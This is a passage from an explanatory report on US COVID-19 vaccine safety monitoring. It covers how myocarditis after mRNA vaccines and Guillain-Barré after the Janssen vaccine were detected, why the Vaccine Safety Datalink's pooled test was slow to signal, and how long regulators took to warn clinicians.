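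The VSD's main weekly test was weak here because its health plans gave few Janssen doses, about 467,000 by mid-November. As with the stroke signal, the test compared people in their first three weeks after vaccination with similar people who, on the same day, were in their next three. Most recipients had been vaccinated within a short period, so few such comparisons were possible. In November the estimated rate was six times as high in the first three weeks as in the next three, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 147.8, and the result still did not meet the threshold for a signal.

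A direct comparison with the millions of mRNA vaccine recipients in the VSD gave a much clearer answer. Guillain-Barré syndrome was 20.6 times as frequent in the three weeks after a Janssen dose as after an mRNA dose (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 64.7). After Janssen doses, the rate in those weeks was 32.4 cases per 100,000 person-years (Markowitz et al.), or about 19 cases per million doses. This estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that VAERS had received reports of fewer than half the cases.

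ACIP met again in December 2021 to weigh both harms. By then nine people had died of the clotting disorder. The committee recommended the mRNA vaccines over the Janssen vaccine, and CDC published the recommendation in January 2022. On 5 May 2022 FDA limited the Janssen vaccine to adults who could not or would not get a different COVID-19 vaccine.

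## Who first noticed heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines, and when did regulators act?

Israeli health officials first raised myocarditis with US agencies at the end of February 2021. US military doctors then assembled the first convincing group of American cases. FDA added a warning to both mRNA vaccines on 25 June, 117 days after Israel's inquiry reached CDC. By comparison, regulators had paused the Janssen vaccine only 25 days after the first VAERS report of clots. Myocarditis was harder to recognize because infections also cause it in young people, and few young Americans received the vaccines in the first months. A Senate subcommittee has since also accused officials of holding back a warning.

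### Israel's inquiry

Israel began vaccinating people aged 16 and over in late January 2021, while the United States was still concentrating on older people. On 28 February, CDC staff learned that Israel's health ministry was receiving many reports of myocarditis in young people after Pfizer's vaccine and wanted contacts at CDC and FDA. The emails that record this are among 2,473 pages that Ron Johnson, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, obtained by subpoena and published with a report by his subcommittee's majority staff (Office of Sen. Ron Johnson, *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report*, 2025).

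On 9 and 10 March, FDA and CDC staff drafted a reply to Israel titled *Summary of VAERS Reports of myocarditis, pericarditis and myopericarditis*. According to the memo, Israel had about 40 cases in people aged 16 to 30 but had given no details. A VAERS search on 23 February had found 27 American cases, or 0.7 per million doses: 14 of pericarditis, six of myocarditis and seven of both. FDA had reached no conclusion about the cause. It is unclear whether anyone sent the reply.

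The rate of 0.7 was an average over everyone vaccinated so far, most of whom were too old to be at much risk. Many of the 27 cases may also have been coincidental. Twelve followed a first dose and seven a second (the other eight reports did not give the dose), and more than half the patients had only pericarditis. The harm that later studies confirmed was mainly myocarditis after the second dose.

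Lauri Markowitz, who co-led VaST, invited an Israeli official to address the group on 5 April and twice asked specifically for data on deaths. The Israeli ministry's slides also covered myocarditis. By then, VAERS had 97 reports of heart inflammation after the two mRNA vaccines. In draft tables, which the Office of Sen. Ron Johnson also published, CDC did not describe either vaccine's count as above the background rate.

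### Twenty-three men in the US military

At the 12 April meeting where VaST reviewed the six Janssen clotting cases, Renata Engler, a consultant to the Defense Health Agency, described a cluster of myocarditis cases among people vaccinated through the military. She warned that V-safe, CDC's text-message survey of vaccinated people, might miss such cases because none of the ten symptoms it listed concerned the heart.

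Jay Montgomery of Walter Reed National Military Medical Center led the team that published the military cases on 29 June, in *Myocarditis Following Immunization With mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021). The series describes 23 men, 22 serving and one retired, who developed marked chest pain within four days of an mRNA dose given between January and April. Their median age was 25 (range 20–51), and all the serving men had been healthy and very fit. Sixteen had received Moderna's vaccine and seven Pfizer's. Twenty fell ill after their second dose.

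All 23 had high levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Eight had a heart MRI during the acute illness, and all eight scans fitted the diagnosis. Doctors looked for COVID-19, other infections, poor blood supply to the heart and autoimmune disease, and found no other cause. Symptoms cleared within a week in 16 men, but seven still had chest pain at publication, as Kime (2021) reported in *DoD Confirms*.

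The military gave more than 2.8 million mRNA doses in those four months, so 23 cases is only about 8 per million. The excess stood out among male service members, the group most affected. They had received 436,000 second doses, after which the team expected at most eight cases and found 19, according to Stars and Stripes. (The twentieth second-dose case was the retired man.) If the expected number was eight, the probability of seeing 19 or more by chance was about 1 in 1,500. For service members of both sexes, MDedge reports at most 10 expected cases after 544,000 second doses, and the same 19 observed.

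The estimate of eight expected cases was probably too high. At the background rate CDC researchers later used for men aged 18 to 24, fewer than one case would occur in the week after 436,000 doses.

The military was a good place to find this harm. Troops are mostly young and the team counted only men, so fewer people at low risk diluted the rate. The patients were so fit that chest pain with a high troponin level had few other likely explanations. They also shared one health system, so its doctors could compare cases and count the doses given.

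Military doctors also had a precedent from 2003, when at least ten service members developed myocarditis after smallpox vaccination. Until 2021, the smallpox vaccine was the only vaccine with an established causal link to the condition.

CDC distrusted the military data partly because doctors watched troops closely. On 19 April Tom Shimabukuro wrote to colleagues that the Defense Department and Israel "think they have a signal", but that the military data might contain "a lot of ascertainment bias", meaning that doctors who look harder find more cases. For example, a military doctor might order a troponin test for a young man whom a civilian clinic would send home.

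This bias could explain part of the excess, but not the pattern by dose. At least as many service members must have received a first dose as a second, and extra testing should have found cases after both. If a case were equally likely after either dose, the chance of 20 or more of the 23 cases following the second would be about 1 in 4,000.

This case series could not measure the true rate of myocarditis because it included only people who sought care for chest pain and whose doctors diagnosed the condition. It had no unvaccinated group examined in the same way, and the expected number of cases came from imprecise historical data and ranged from zero to eight. It also had no female patients and no long follow-up. The team described the true incidence as unknown and asked for further surveillance.

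### From "no signal" to a warning

Israel's figures became public in late April, when *Israel to investigate mysterious heart inflammation cases following Pfizer jab* (Odenheimer, 2021) reported 62 cases among more than five million people vaccinated. The rate was 1 in 100,000 overall and 1 in 20,000 among men aged 18 to 30. Two of the patients had died. The health ministry said its study did not show with certainty that cases had increased, and Pfizer said it had seen no more myocarditis than would normally occur. Nachman Ash, Israel's coronavirus commissioner, thought the vaccine's benefit was so great that even a confirmed link would not justify any action.

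CDC later found 52 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among American men aged 18 to 24, very close to the Israeli estimate for young men of one in 20,000, or 50 per million.

On 27 April CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, told reporters that the agency had deliberately looked for a signal in more than 200 million doses and had not seen one. She said CDC was in touch with the Defense Department about 14 cases there. Erman (2021), in *U.S. CDC has not seen link between heart inflammation and COVID-19 vaccines*, pointed out that the American programme had started with older people, while the concern was about younger people. About 17.9 million people under 30 had received at least one dose. Even 200 extra cases, all in young men, would raise the rate across 200 million doses by only one case per million.

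VaST discussed the subject again on 17 May. Members concluded that the cases occurred mostly in adolescents and young adults, more often in males, more often after the second dose, and typically within four days of vaccination. CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) for that meeting notes that rates in CDC's own systems had not differed from the expected baseline. Members still wanted clinicians to know about the reports.

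A week later, according to CDC's report on the meeting of 24 May, VAERS now had more cases than expected among people aged 16 to 24 in the 30 days after a second dose, although the Vaccine Safety Datalink still showed no difference. Johnson's staff, citing a timeline in the Epoch Times, count 54 reports in March, 158 in April and 487 in May. More young people were reaching their second dose, and news coverage probably encouraged doctors to report.

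CDC posted guidance for clinicians on 28 May. In early June, Israeli officials reported a probable link between Pfizer's vaccine and myocarditis in young men. At VaST's meeting on 21 June, members asked to change "potential association" in their presentation to "likely association". ACIP met two days later, and FDA's Doran Fink told the committee that the agency would quickly add a warning to the vaccines' fact sheets, as Pink Sheet's *mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines To Add Warning Language On Myocarditis Risk* reported. FDA added the warning on 25 June.

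### The benefits and risks ACIP weighed

By 11 June VAERS had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis or pericarditis after mRNA vaccines. CDC physicians gave priority to 484 recent reports in people under 30 and had confirmed 323 of them (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021, *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients*). Of these patients, 309 went to hospital and none had died. Reports of cases in the week after a second dose came to 40.6 per million doses among males aged 12 to 29, compared with 4.2 among females of the same age and 2.4 among older men.

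CDC then estimated what a million second doses would prevent over 120 days and how many myocarditis cases they would cause. It assumed that two doses were 95% effective and that COVID-19 rates would stay at their late-May levels.

| Per million second doses | Males aged 12 to 29 | Males aged 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases prevented | 11,000 | 15,300 |
| Hospital admissions prevented | 560 | 4,598 |
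| Intensive care admissions prevented | 138 | 1,242 |
| Deaths prevented | 6 | 700 |
| Myocarditis cases expected | 39 to 47 | 3 to 4 |

Nearly every confirmed myocarditis patient went to hospital, so the fairest comparison for the younger group is between the 560 admissions vaccination prevented and the fewer than 50 it caused. The two numbers would be equal only if VAERS had missed more than nine in ten cases. ACIP concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks in every age group and kept its recommendation for everyone aged 12 and over.

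That conclusion looks sound for young men as a whole. But the estimate credited the second dose with all the benefit of full vaccination, although the first dose gives some protection and most of the heart risk came with the second. It therefore could not show whether boys would do better with one dose or a longer gap between doses. It also grouped males aged 12 to 29 together, although the reporting rate among boys aged 12 to 17 was 62.8 per million, about 50% higher than the group's average. CDC also did not count the possible benefit of preventing long-lasting symptoms after COVID-19 or a serious inflammatory syndrome that the infection can cause in children.

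### How common was it?

The most detailed American figures come from VAERS. In *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,991 reports received through August 2021. They classified 1,626 as probable or definite myocarditis, rejected 208 and lacked enough information to judge 157. Half the patients were 21 or younger, and 82% were male. Where the dose was known, 82% of cases followed the second dose. The researchers used insurance records from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how many cases would be expected without vaccination.

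| Age | Males: cases per million second doses | Males: expected | Females: cases per million second doses | Females: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 | 70.7 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| 16 to 17 | 105.9 | 1.3 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| 18 to 24 | 52.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 25 to 29 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 30 to 39 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 40 to 49 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 50 to 64 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

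These rates are for Pfizer's vaccine and cover the seven days after the dose. The highest rate, among boys aged 16 and 17, was about 1 in 9,400, nearly 80 times the expected rate. Among men aged 50 to 64, the rate was no higher than expected. Moderna's rate among men aged 18 to 24 was similar to Pfizer's, at 56.3.

VAERS misses some cases, so the true rates were probably higher. Among more than 2.5 million vaccinated people aged 16 and over in Israel, researchers reviewing records found 54 cases, or 2.13 per 100,000 people (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 2.70). Males aged 16 to 29 had the highest rate. According to a summary in *Severe Myocarditis in a Female Following mRNA-1273 Vaccine*, 76% of the cases were mild and 22% intermediate. One patient's heart could not pump enough blood, and another patient died of an unknown cause after leaving hospital.

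Goddard and colleagues estimated the risk for Americans of both sexes aged 5 to 39 at about 1 in 200,000 after the first dose, 1 in 30,000 after the second and 1 in 50,000 after a first booster. The warning that FDA (2025) required for both vaccines gives about 8 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis per million doses of the 2023–24 vaccines in people under 65, and about 27 per million in males aged 12 to 24. FDA had first proposed 38 per million for males aged 16 to 25, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA finalizes myocarditis label updates for COVID vaccines*. Recent estimates are lower than those for 2021, perhaps partly because most people receiving the 2023–24 vaccines had been vaccinated before, and the risk appears lower after a booster than after a second dose.

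COVID-19 also causes myocarditis, apparently more often than the vaccines do. *New Study Provides Insight on Health Effects for Troops Who Got Myocarditis* (2024) cites a Pentagon report to Congress that put the rate among service members at 57 cases per 100,000 person-years, compared with 98 among those who caught COVID-19 in 2021. Scripps News' *FDA may add its strongest warning labels to mRNA COVID-19 vaccines* cites a tenfold difference between infection and vaccination.

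McCrear (2026), in *Unvaccinated COVID-19 Infection Tied to Higher Myocarditis Risk*, reports a study of four million children and young adults. Those who caught COVID-19 while unvaccinated had higher risks of myocarditis, pericarditis and death than those who received Pfizer's vaccine and were not infected. These groups don't fully match the options a family has, because vaccinated people can still catch COVID-19 and some unvaccinated people never do. For these outcomes, the case for vaccination is stronger when a person is more likely to be infected and when the vaccine is better at preventing infection.

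### Lasting injury and deaths

Most patients recovered quickly. Among people under 30 in the VAERS study, 87% of those with a known outcome had no remaining symptoms when they left hospital. An FDA-funded study followed 333 young patients from 38 hospitals and recorded no cardiac deaths or heart transplants. But among those who had a second MRI scan, about five months after vaccination, 60% still had a marker of heart muscle injury. FDA says the significance of these scans is unknown, and both manufacturers must study the long-term effects.

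CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion piece from 2026, summarizes studies from other countries. In France, none of 558 people aged 12 to 49 with myocarditis after vaccination died in hospital, and 0.2% died over the next 18 months, compared with 1.3% of people whose myocarditis followed COVID-19. In South Korea, researchers confirmed 184 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis among 3.7 million vaccinated adolescents. Twenty cases were severe, and two patients needed a machine to do the work of the heart and lungs, but none died.

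Some cases have been fatal, though. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's vaccine centre, told staff that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten of 96 American children whose deaths were recorded in VAERS. But in a review dated 5 December, FDA's own safety scientists judged the link to vaccination certain in no case, probable in two, possible in five and unlikely in 62, and could not assess the other 27. "Probable" meant that another explanation was unlikely, and "possible" meant that the timing fitted but something else could also explain the death.

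In one of the probable cases, a healthy seven-year-old boy fell ill 12 days after his first dose and died two days later. The autopsy showed myocarditis, and CDC's laboratory found none of the viruses it tested for. Manufacturers had distributed more than 138 million doses labelled for children. If the vaccines caused all seven probable and possible deaths, the rate would be about one death per 20 million doses distributed. Unreported deaths or unused doses would make the true rate higher.

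The reviewers recommended a boxed warning, FDA's strongest kind, that would mention fatal outcomes, but they did not propose changing who should receive the vaccines. Ten days later, FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency had no plans for such a warning, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Chief Says No Plans to Put Boxed Warning on Covid Vaccines* (2025). Johnson has continued to demand records. On 20 November 2026 he released another internal FDA memo on deaths, according to KFIZ's *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (2026).

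### Did US agencies wait too long?

Johnson's staff conclude that officials knew about the risk of myocarditis, played it down and delayed telling the public. Their best evidence concerns a national alert that CDC drafted in May 2021 but never sent. It would have gone out through the Health Alert Network, CDC's main channel for urgent messages to clinicians and health departments.

On 23 May Walensky read a draft of the alert and wrote that she was fine with it, but Janet Woodcock, FDA's acting commissioner, told her that the agency did not concur with it "as written". By 26 May officials had settled on a web page instead. The next day Peter Marks, Prasad's predecessor, said he had concerns about the web page if the conditions had "not actually signaled", and asked why CDC was publishing it when paediatricians already seemed to know about them. VaST had heard three days earlier that VAERS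 did show an excess of cases in young people, but Johnson's staff could not establish whether Marks knew this.

The web page also omitted the draft alert's advice that doctors consider keeping patients out of strenuous sport for at least three months while the heart recovered. CDC staff had meanwhile told people at Pfizer and Moderna about the plans. On 25 May the White House sent health officials talking points claiming that CDC did "not have cause for concern", which is hard to defend because VaST had discussed the excess the day before.

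In the agencies' favour, the evidence was weak for most of the spring. In mid-April there was no signal from VAERS, the VSD, the FDA or the Department of Veterans Affairs, and Israel's health ministry was still undecided later that month. Officials had also just seen the Janssen pause sharply reduce demand for that vaccine. In an agency email on 25 May, the writer explained that people did not "want to appear alarmist".

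In February, officials had an inquiry about some 40 cases, with no details, and 27 unremarkable reports of their own. Walensky spoke publicly about the military investigation in April, and CDC posted VaST's conclusions of 17 May on its website. The documents do not support the idea that officials concealed a known danger from February onwards.

The delay after 17 May is harder to justify. Telling doctors what to look for requires much less proof than announcing that a vaccine causes harm, and VaST had asked for clinicians to be told even though the rates still looked normal. Waiting for a signal from VAERS was also partly circular, because doctors who didn't know of the risk were unlikely to report cases. On the day of that meeting, John Su, who worked on VAERS at CDC, told colleagues that his team had looked for myocarditis reports and "we're not finding them", apparently because doctors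 were not filing them. An alert would probably have brought in more reports, as publicity did after the RotaShield suspension.

In April 2026, a second report from Johnson's subcommittee criticized how FDA analyzed vaccine safety data. Ana Szarfman, a safety-data expert at the agency, used a modified data-mining method and found dozens of statistically significant signals that the usual analysis had missed, according to Lucas (2026), in *Senate Report*. Johnson contends that FDA officials learned in March 2021 that their method could hide such signals, according to KFIZ's *The Story the Media* (2026). For example, if Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines both cause myocarditis, reports about each one raise the baseline for judging the other. A better method might have prompted an earlier look at myocarditis, but a statistical excess of reports would still have needed the same checks of age, dose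 and medical records.

Earlier notice might not have prevented many cases, since ACIP kept recommending the vaccines after it had the full figures. It would have mattered most to families of 12- to 15-year-olds. FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine for that group on 10 May, in an announcement that did not mention myocarditis, and the formal warning came more than six weeks later. Pfizer's doses were three weeks apart, so many of those children could have had both by then. With a notice in mid-May, their parents and doctors would have known what chest pain after the second dose might mean, and some families might have chosen to wait.

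## Why did the Vaccine Safety Datalink's main test miss the heart inflammation?

The VSD's analysts had tested for myocarditis and pericarditis every week since vaccination began. On 23 June 2021, two days before FDA added its warning, Shimabukuro's *COVID-19 Vaccine safety updates* (2021) gave ACIP two results from their records. In the VSD's main test, which covered all ages, the rate of heart inflammation in the three weeks after an mRNA dose was 1.07 times the comparison rate, which is practically no increase. Among people aged 12 to 39, the rate in the first week was 10 times the comparison rate. The main test did not produce a signal until at least late August.

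### How the weekly comparison worked

Eight health plans with 10.2 million members aged 12 and over took part. Analysts watched 23 outcomes. Some, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome and seizures, came from earlier vaccine studies, and others, such as heart attacks, were known or suspected effects of COVID-19. The analysts included facial paralysis and appendicitis because of imbalances in the vaccine trials, and added two clotting conditions as concerns emerged. They ran statistical tests on 19 outcomes and only counted cases of the other four, which included anaphylaxis.

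On each day that a vaccinated person fell ill, the analysts compared people who were 1 to 21 days past their most recent dose (the risk interval) with people who were 22 to 42 days past theirs (the comparison interval). They compared only people of the same age group, sex, race or ethnicity, and health plan. If someone developed myocarditis on 3 June, a person last vaccinated on 30 May would be in the risk interval, and a person last vaccinated on 3 May would be in the comparison interval. The rate ratio is the rate of illness in the risk interval divided by the rate in the comparison interval.

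A result counted as a signal if its one-sided P value was below .0048, meaning that chance alone would produce an excess at least that large less than about once in 200 tries. Klein, Lewis and colleagues (2021) used this threshold in *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* to keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% over two years of weekly tests. Earlier studies had used a threshold for the log likelihood ratio for the same purpose.

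Comparing vaccinated people with each other avoids some serious biases. Unvaccinated people were not an ideal baseline because those who refused the vaccine differed from those first in line for it in early 2021. Historical rates were not ideal either, because the pandemic had changed how often people saw a doctor. Nicola Klein of Kaiser Permanente, who led the work, still preferred this design two years later but admitted that outsiders found it hard to understand (Klein (2023), in *Rapid Generation of Vaccine Safety Evidence During COVID-19*).

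The design was slow to work for newly eligible groups, though, because a second dose restarted the count of days. A 14-year-old who had Pfizer doses on 12 May and 2 June would not enter the comparison interval until 24 June. So for most of June, a classmate who fell ill had few comparators, and a case with none adds nothing to the ratio. This may be why the comparison left out some confirmed cases. Klein reports in *Rapid Cycle Analysis to Monitor the Safety of COVID-19 Vaccines* that by 21 August reviewers had confirmed 22 cases among 12- to 17-year-olds in the three weeks after a dose, but the comparison included only 18.

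### How pooling hid the excess

By 26 June the plans had given 11.8 million mRNA doses to 6.2 million people, whose average age was 49. No outcome had produced a signal. For myocarditis and pericarditis, Klein, Lewis and colleagues found a rate ratio of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.79). In a separate analysis of confirmed cases among people aged 12 to 39 in days 0 to 7 after vaccination, they found a ratio of 9.83 (3.35 to 35.77) and 6.3 extra cases per million doses.

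Dividing the number of cases by the ratio gives roughly the number to expect if the vaccines had no effect.

| Data to 26 June 2021 | Cases | Expected | Extra | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 12 to 39, days 0 to 7 | 29 | 3 | 26 | 9.83 |
| All ages, days 1 to 21 | 87 | 74 | 13 | 1.18 |

Twenty-six extra cases are much easier to notice when analysts expect three than when they expect the 60 or more that would occur anyway in people of all ages over three weeks. If the 87 cases included all 26 and the vaccines caused no others, 61 would have occurred anyway, for a ratio of 87 ÷ 61, or about 1.4.

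The actual ratio was even lower, at 1.18, though chance could easily explain that gap. The two analyses also used somewhat different data, because the main test left out the day of vaccination and relied on diagnosis codes that nobody had checked against medical records. Reviewers later rejected about a fifth of the coded cases they examined in people under 40. Wrong codes are about as likely in one interval as in the other, so they pull the ratio towards 1.

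The main test probably had too little data to detect the heart inflammation. With the data the plans had in late June, the observed ratio had to reach about 1.7 to count as a signal. If the true ratio was 1.4, the chance of that was only about one in five.

Adjusting for age did not solve the problem. The analysts compared teenagers with teenagers and pensioners with pensioners, but they then combined all these comparisons into one average, and most of the cases came from older groups, which had little or no added risk.

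Age and interval both mattered, as Klein's figures for 21 August show.

| Data to 21 August 2021 | Cases | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 12 to 39, days 0 to 7 | 44 | 15.55 |
| Ages 12 to 39, days 0 to 21 | 51 | 5.63 |
| All ages, days 1 to 21 | 115 | 1.57 |

Extending the interval from one week to three added only seven cases but almost tripled the time over which background cases could occur, so the ratio fell by nearly two-thirds. Adding people aged 40 and over then cut what remained of the ratio by more than two-thirds. The P value for the all-ages test was .010, still about twice the threshold.

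A test limited to younger people would have crossed the threshold by then even with the three-week interval, but probably not in early June. On 5 June the three-week ratio for ages 12 to 39 was 3.5, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 15.0, which implies a P value of around .02. The one-week ratio was 10.0 (2.9 to 46.5), which was strong enough to cross the threshold.

A shorter interval might have worked even without splitting the data by age. About a third of the 61 background cases, or 20, would fall in a single week. Adding the 26 extra cases gives 46 against 20 expected, a ratio of 2.3, which would probably have counted as a signal in late June. This rough estimate suggests that one more test per outcome could have made a large difference.

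### Who was in the records

The order of vaccination made the dilution worse. By 12 June the VSD's health plans had given 10.3 million mRNA doses, fewer than 5% to people under 18. *Myocarditis and pericarditis in association with COVID-19 mRNA-vaccination*, by doctors at a Swiss drug-safety centre, says the same order probably explains why the harm wasn't noticed immediately in Switzerland. The first reports reached their centre in March 2021, two months after the vaccines were licensed there.

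Combining the sexes also diluted the excess among young males. *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Technical (VaST) Work Group Assessment* (Lee and Hopkins, 23 June 2021) gave VSD rates of 32.0 cases per million second doses for males aged 12 to 39 and 4.7 for females. By August 2022, the VSD had 45 confirmed cases among boys aged 12 to 17 in the week after a second dose of Pfizer's vaccine. These boys had received 308,046 second doses, so the rate was about 1 in 6,800, compared with about 1 in 52,000 for girls of the same age.

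Unlike narcolepsy after the swine flu vaccine, myocarditis was on the VSD's list. Klein's slides are inconsistent about whether it was there from the start. One groups it with outcomes added because of emerging concerns, but another gives the original number of outcomes as 21 and names only the two clotting conditions as additions, for a total of 23. The mistake was in how analysts grouped the cases.

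The VSD also missed some cases because its first list of diagnosis codes was too narrow. The list covered acute and viral forms of the disease but omitted "myocarditis, unspecified" and a similar code for the pericardium, according to Klein's second set of slides, *Myocarditis Analyses in the Vaccine Safety Datalink*. The VSD later added both codes. Between early October 2021 and mid-January 2022, the number of people aged 18 to 39 with two mRNA doses on record rose by only about 7%, but confirmed cases in the first week after a dose rose from 39 to 79. The wider list probably explains much of that increase.

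But the missing codes probably don't explain why the main test failed. Cases in the comparison interval rose even faster, from 6 to 20, so the ratio for this age group fell from 12.6 to 7.6. A wider list would have given the analysts more cases, but it would also have added background cases at every age.

### The closer look came after outside reports

VSD staff began checking the medical records of younger patients in May 2021, after Israel and the US military had raised the alarm. According to CDC, they still had no excess cases to report to VaST on 24 May, but their analyses suggested a need to watch the data carefully as more young people were vaccinated. By 5 June they had the tenfold ratio, which confirmed a harm that others had already found.

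The analysts chose the age group and interval after hearing where the cases were, but testing them in the health plans' records was still a fair check because the pattern came from other patients: Israelis, American troops and people who had reported to VAERS. If the analysts had searched their own records for the most alarming combination of age and interval, the P value would have meant little.

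As in the MMRV investigation, the Datalink's researchers also searched for clusters of cases without choosing an interval first. This time they checked every run of 1 to 28 days within the eight weeks after a dose. Among people aged 12 to 39, the strongest clusters were in days 0 to 3, 0 to 5 and 0 to 6, each with a P value below one in a million. Reviewers had confirmed 29 cases in the first three weeks after a dose and only three cases in the following three weeks.

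Klein, in *Myocarditis Analyses in the Vaccine Safety Datalink*, reported that the main test showed a signal in data through 9 October, with 138 cases, a ratio of 1.72 and a P value below .001. In the 2023 talk, Klein dated the signal to August. The test on data through 21 August had fallen short, so the signal would have appeared in the last days of the month, unless later corrections to the records changed the date. By late August, FDA's warning was already about two months old.

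In August, the main test gave stronger evidence of a problem with clots in the veins than with myocarditis. The ratio for clots was only 1.20, but with 668 cases the P value was .006, closer to the threshold than the P value for myocarditis. As with the later stroke signal, a small bias could explain this result because the illness is common.

### What FDA's separate monitoring found

The FDA ran its own near real-time monitoring using insurance claims, mostly comparing rates after vaccination with historical rates. It used Medicare records for people aged 65 and over and commercial insurance records for younger people, so the data were already divided by age.

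This produced several alarms in people over 65. On 12 July 2021, FDA's *Initial Results of Near Real-Time Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) disclosed four possible harms of Pfizer's vaccine: heart attacks, clots in the lungs, low platelet counts and a disorder of clotting throughout the body. The VSD, VAERS and the Department of Veterans Affairs had not found any of them. FDA pointed out that many early recipients of Pfizer's vaccine were old and already ill, and it saw no reason to delay vaccination. In December 2022 it said it had found no new causal relationship between the vaccine and these possible harms.

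Historical rates were probably a large part of the problem. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* that the American signals in older people disappeared when researchers adjusted for trends over time and used background rates from the pandemic.

The FDA's tests of younger people did detect myocarditis and pericarditis. A signal appeared among people aged 12 to 64, and a later study of children found one at ages 12 to 17 in all three insurance databases it used. Of the 13 outcomes analysts tested in children aged 5 to 17, only myocarditis or pericarditis produced a signal.

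The results for very young children were less clear. FDA's tests gave a signal for seizures at ages 2 to 4 after Pfizer's vaccine and 2 to 5 after Moderna's. In the VSD, children from six months to about five years old had seizures at nearly the same rate in the first three weeks after a dose as in the next three (ratios of 1.02 and 1.09 for the two vaccines). The VSD had only a few dozen cases, so it could not rule out a moderate increase. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* acknowledges that its method's results can depend on which comparison rate is used and cannot establish cause.

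### The cost of smaller groups

The VSD could address this by running every test separately by age and with more than one interval, but that would raise more false alarms. With 19 outcomes, each carrying a 5% risk of a false signal over two years, the VSD could expect about one false signal even if the vaccines were harmless. Using four age groups and two intervals would increase the number of tests to 152 and the expected number of false signals to about seven or eight.

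Analysts could prevent this by lowering each test's threshold eightfold, from .0048 to .0006. The myocarditis result of 26 June would still have passed, because its confidence interval implies a P value of around .0001. A weaker harm might not pass. If the vaccines had only doubled the rate in the same young group, the analysts would have seen about six cases instead of the three they expected. Chance alone produces six or more cases about 8% of the time, so six cases would not count as a signal under either threshold.

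Smaller groups also leave very few cases in the comparison interval. In data through 9 October 2021, Moderna recipients aged 18 to 39 had 22 confirmed cases in the week after a dose and one in the comparison interval. The ratio was 37.5, with a confidence interval of 6.7 to 803. One more comparison case would have cut the ratio roughly in half. Klein advised people to look at the lower end of the confidence interval, which is sensible because even 6.7 is a large increase. For other outcomes, the confidence interval was too wide to be useful. Among the youngest Pfizer recipients, the VSD had one case of appendicitis in each of the two periods being compared, and the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.01 to 26.

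Using a historical rate would have avoided this shortage of comparison cases. If analysts had known to expect three cases in the young group's first week, the 29 cases would have given a log likelihood ratio of about 40, twelve times the threshold in the RotaShield replay. About a twelfth of the data, or some 350,000 doses, might then have been enough. But the rate of myocarditis before the vaccines is uncertain. For men aged 18 to 24 in the week after a second dose, Shimabukuro put the expected number of cases nationally at 1 to 8, while VAERS had 219 reports. If the VSD's analysts had expected nine cases instead of three, they would have needed about a quarter of the data, or roughly a million doses.

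These estimates are for typical recipients aged 12 to 39. Early in the campaign, the health plans gave mostly first doses, which carried less risk, so the test would have needed more doses to detect the inflammation.

Jeong and colleagues tried a similar remedy on South Korean records. They tested each age group, vaccine type and dose separately, month by month, as if the vaccination campaign were under way. Among people aged 18 to 39, a signal for myocarditis after mRNA vaccines appeared on 30 September 2021, based on 11 cases after the first dose and seven after the second. South Korea's disease agency did not announce that the vaccines caused myocarditis until March 2022.

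False alarms were less of a problem than the number of tests would suggest. The researchers tested up to 72 combinations of age, vaccine and dose for heart attacks and for an inflammation of the colon. They included the colon condition because vaccines should not cause it. With a 5% risk of a false signal in each test, they could expect three or four, but they found none. One reason may be that the tests looked for an increase beyond a preset margin, so a slight bias was less likely to cause a false alarm.

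The Korean result probably makes the method look faster than it would have been. By September 2021 doctors there had heard about myocarditis cases abroad, so they were more likely to diagnose it. Insurance claims can also take three to six months or more to become available. The researchers did not correct for the number of groups, and one of their signals, for myocarditis after a protein-based vaccine, was based on two cases. They also analyzed both sexes together.

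For myocarditis, I'd expect the benefit of splitting by age to have been well worth a few extra false alarms.

A result of 26 extra cases against three expected is strong enough to hold up under almost any correction. But somebody has to investigate each signal, and the VSD's staff were already short of time. They also compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people every week, but Klein said that these results sat "on the shelf" in case a concern arose and that staff rarely examined them.

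## How much exposure had built up before regulators acted?

By 25 June 2021, when the FDA added the myocarditis warning, American clinics had given about 321 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only 11 or 12 million of those were second doses for males aged 12 to 29, but that number is a much better guide to how much evidence existed, because this group suffered most of the harm.

The table compares four episodes, counting days from the first US dose, or from licensing for RotaShield. The first alert is the first VAERS report or the first news of cases from abroad. The first action is the first official advice to doctors about the harm.

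| Harm | First alert | First action | Exposure in the group most at risk, by first action | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intussusception, RotaShield | Day 109, up to 0.6 million doses | Day 318, about 1.7 million doses | 0.5 to 1 million infants | Pause, then withdrawal on day 410 |
| Anaphylaxis, Pfizer | Before the first US dose | By day 23, about 5 million doses | Not known | Clinical guidance |
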